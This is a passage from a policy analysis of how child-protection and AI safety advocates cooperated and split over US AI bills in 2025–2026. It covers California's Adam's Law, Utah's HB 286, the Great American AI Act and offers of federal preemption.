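The deal with OpenAI may have made Adam's Law possible. The company had fought AB 1064 but endorsed SB 1119, and *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) connects that support with the company's work on the ballot measure. The rest of the industry was less supportive, and in July the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Steyer's main achievement may have been splitting OpenAI from the trade associations.

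But Newsom had already promised, when he vetoed AB 1064, to work on another bill the following year. The deal's critics also did more than its makers to shape the provisions on lawsuits. Most plausibly, the ballot measure led OpenAI to negotiate, and the critics then made the terms tougher. No one can tell how the bill would have fared without the measure or the critics.

OpenAI also gave up less than its endorsement suggests, because it already predicted users' ages, offered parental controls and ran a teen version of ChatGPT. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained that annual risk assessments and audits would burden small companies disproportionately. A large company can easily support rules it mostly follows already, especially if its smaller rivals don't follow them.

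AI safety groups got rather little from the bill. Its audits check whether a company complies with its duties to children, but nobody has to test whether the model could help with a biological weapon. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* records that Encode supported the bill from an early stage. Encode later asked legislators to strengthen it.

Leicht warned of this kind of outcome in *AI & Child Safety*, before the ballot fight. Leicht argued that AI companies would welcome narrow measures such as age gates and special modes for children, because these would use up the political pressure for broader rules and help companies shift responsibility. If a child got past an age check and came to harm, the company could blame the child, the parents or the school.

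OpenAI's first ballot initiative, which mostly repeated existing law, fits this prediction well. Adam's Law fits it less well, because it regulates what chatbots do and lets families sue. There is also little sign that the pressure has run out. California enacted SB 53 within weeks of SB 243, so legislators addressed both child safety and advanced models in the same session.

### Utah's HB 286 and the charge of smuggling

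One way to keep the partners together is to put both sets of demands in one bill. Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, tried this in January 2026 with HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. Most of what follows about the bill comes from *The AI Safety Racket*, an openly hostile article in The Dossier. The article is better evidence of how opponents attacked the bill than of what its supporters intended.

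According to The Dossier, HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and protect child users, and would have protected employees who reported safety problems. Its revenue and computing thresholds were similar to those in SB 53. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, lobbied for it. Parents testified about chatbots that had groomed their children, and a poll commissioned by the Secure AI Project found 91% support among Republicans.

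The article accuses these groups of using children to "smuggle" AI regulation into conservative states. It traces their funding to donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work. It also notes that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill.

The accusation does not describe the bill well. According to the article itself, the text openly applied to frontier developers and the title did not mention children, so any legislator who read the bill would have known what it covered. Lobbyists also routinely give money to legislators who already agree with them.

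It is stronger as a description of the campaign. Encode reportedly presented opposition to HB 286 as an attack on children, although much of the bill concerned something else. Support in a poll is also weak evidence that voters wanted all of the bill's provisions. If the child-protection duties applied only to companies above the revenue threshold, a small companion app would probably have been exempt, and parents who testified about such an app would have helped to pass a law that did not cover it.

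White House opposition hurt Utah's HB 286 more than the article did. In a 12 February letter quoted by The Dossier, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The session ended in March without a floor vote.

A Utah bill that only protected children might have fared better. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them not to propose preempting lawful state protections for children. Including the duties on frontier developers may therefore have hurt Utah's child-protection advocates. But they also received staff, polling and lobbyists they might not have had otherwise, so it is hard to say whether they lost overall.

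*On AI and Children*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a milder version of the smuggling charge. It argues that some political actors see child safety as a useful "entry point" for a broader fight against AI. That is probably true of some people, but Encode has campaigned openly on both child safety and catastrophic risks, and a group can care about both.

Still, suspicion can do harm even when it is unfair. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss arguments that they can connect to the major funders. If legislators come to think that AI safety donors arranged parents' testimony, the parents lose some of the credibility that made them valuable allies. Leicht recommends that narrow organisations campaign on issues their members plainly care about. His example is Encode, which combines youth advocacy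 with bills on CSAM, a narrower focus than that of HB 286.

### The Great American AI Act

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered AI safety groups much of what they had asked for. Their Great American AI Act was a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have given more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. In exchange, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

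Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains that the advertisements attacked preemption but did not discuss what the draft would do for safety.

Leicht attributes the rejection to two decisions by AI safety groups. They chose to wait, because they believed that public concern was growing and that they would get better terms later. They had also committed to the alliance that defeated the moratorium, which included Democratic activists, the populist right, labour unions and child-protection groups. Most of these allies would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on advanced models, because they would lose their own state laws and gain nothing they wanted. Such an alliance may be unable to agree on a bill to pass, even if it is very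 good at blocking them.

Leicht thinks the main harm is to future negotiations. A politician might care about dangerous AI but disagree with the alliance about privacy, copyright or technology regulation in general. After seeing the advertisements against Trahan, that politician has less reason to propose a compromise.

The evidence for Leicht's account is suggestive but incomplete. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes preemption only until strong federal rules exist, and this draft has come closest so far to testing that position. The group may have opposed the draft because the alliance constrained it, but it may equally have thought the federal rules too weak or the preemption too broad. Advertisements do not show which explanation is right, because campaigners choose arguments they expect to persuade voters, which may differ from their own reasons.

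Leicht also concedes that the draft was probably never going to pass, and describes both decisions as reasonable. So the alliance more likely stopped AI safety groups from exploring a deal than prevented one.

A good reply, which Leicht takes seriously, is that Democrats will probably lead any effort to regulate technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against organised labour, child-protection groups, industry and public opinion at once. A federal bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. If AI safety groups accepted preemption and their allies turned on them, the groups might end up with neither a deal nor allies.

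The election results so far support this reply. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Public First, a campaign-finance network connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Public First and a pro-industry group both spent very large sums, and Bores lost. Money was evidently not enough. The moratorium fight and Adam's Law, by contrast, show what a bill about children can achieve with very broad support.

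Leicht instead concludes from the same defeat that donors should fund many separate AI safety groups, so that a pro-business moderate and a left-wing populist could each find one to work with. A dispute over labour or child safety then need not block the rules on advanced models. Some AI safety groups might endorse a draft like Trahan and Obernolte's while others opposed it. But the draft would still have the same effect on state laws, so child-protection groups affected by it would still have reason to fight it.

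### Separate laws, a common framework or no alliance

Miles Brundage worries about a patchwork of laws, which is a different reason to be uneasy about separate child-safety bills. Transformer adds that such laws could leave gaps between them and pull companies in different directions. Brundage would prefer federal rules that make the leading companies disclose how well their safety and security practices work and submit those practices to audits, which would also cover risks to children.

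In California, the industry association TechNet told legislators in 2026 that SB 243 overlapped with the bill that became Adam's Law. SB 243 requires regular reminders to take a break, while the other bill, as then drafted, required periodic notices that the child was talking to an AI. Both required procedures for users at risk of self-harm, but the details differed. TechNet had an obvious interest in fewer rules, and a company could often satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. Even so, the overlap arose between two bills by the same senator, in one state, within a year.

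The patchwork argument is awkward for the alliance because companies use it to argue for preemption. Brundage's solution would at least be harder to split, since neither camp could easily trade away the other's part if the same auditor had to examine both risks to children and dangerous capabilities. Utah's experience suggests that opponents would call such a bill a disguise for something else. Small companion apps would also still need separate rules, because Brundage's framework is for the leading developers.

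Some AI safety supporters would rather not have this alliance. In an online discussion among them, one participant argued that most child-safety activism does great harm and was useful in this case only by coincidence. Another replied that child-safety campaigners are among the few who have won restrictions on AI that companies enforce, and pointed out that companies filter images more strictly than text. The second participant agreed that some campaigns, such as Fairplay's effort to keep Google's Gemini away from children under 13, had nothing to do with the risks that worried them.

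The critic has some evidence of harm, since FOSTA closed lawful services and age checks have exposed people's documents. But these are objections to particular laws, and an AI safety group can support pre-release testing without supporting ID checks. The reply is also less conclusive than it sounds, because possessing or producing CSAM can be a serious crime, which gives companies a strong reason to filter images even if nobody campaigns for it.

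### Offers that suit only one partner

Preemption is the easiest way to divide the alliance, because companies want it badly and Congress can choose which state laws to exempt. The table is a simplified list of the main possibilities.

| What Congress might pass | Child-protection groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep state laws on chatbots | Keep state laws on advanced models |
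| Preemption that spares only child-safety laws | Keep state laws on chatbots | Lose state laws on advanced models and get nothing back |
| Preemption of all state AI laws, with federal rules for advanced models | Lose state laws on chatbots | Exchange a few states' laws for national ones |
| KOSA, with preemption of all state AI laws | Gain a duty of care for social media, lose state laws on chatbots | Lose state laws on advanced models |
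| Federal minimum standards on both subjects, with states free to go further | Gain | Gain |

Cruz and Blackburn's compromise was temporary, conditional preemption that spared child-safety laws, and Trump's executive order took a similar approach. If Congress passed a clean version, Californian families could still sue under Adam's Law, but SB 53 would be preempted. The Great American AI Act would have favoured AI safety groups instead. Leicht describes it as preempting laws on AI development, which might have left some chatbot laws standing, but child-protection groups would have had to trust courts to distinguish the two. Meta's reported willingness to accept KOSA in return for blocking state AI laws was another offer to child-protection groups, though a worse one.

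Either camp could accept an offer that abandons the other, even though it may need the other's help in the next fight, because a law brings benefits now, while the partner's future support is uncertain and the partner may be negotiating too. A single organisation can also make a deal without the rest of its camp. When Common Sense Media made its agreement with OpenAI, its former allies had to react to terms they had not seen, and it took them weeks of public criticism to get the matter back to the legislature. In Congress, one respected organisation's endorsement might give enough members the political cover to vote for a deal.

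The partners could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to accept only federal minimum standards. Common Sense Media already takes this position, but Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode have kept the option of accepting preemption. A joint commitment would remove that option and leave companies with much less reason to support any federal law. AI safety groups that expect dangerous models within a year or two might find that unacceptable, while a child-protection group with a new state law to defend could wait for one.

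A bill that satisfied both camps could still be bad for privacy. Congress could combine strict rules for advanced models with mandatory ID checks for chatbots, and most of the people who had to show ID would belong to neither camp.
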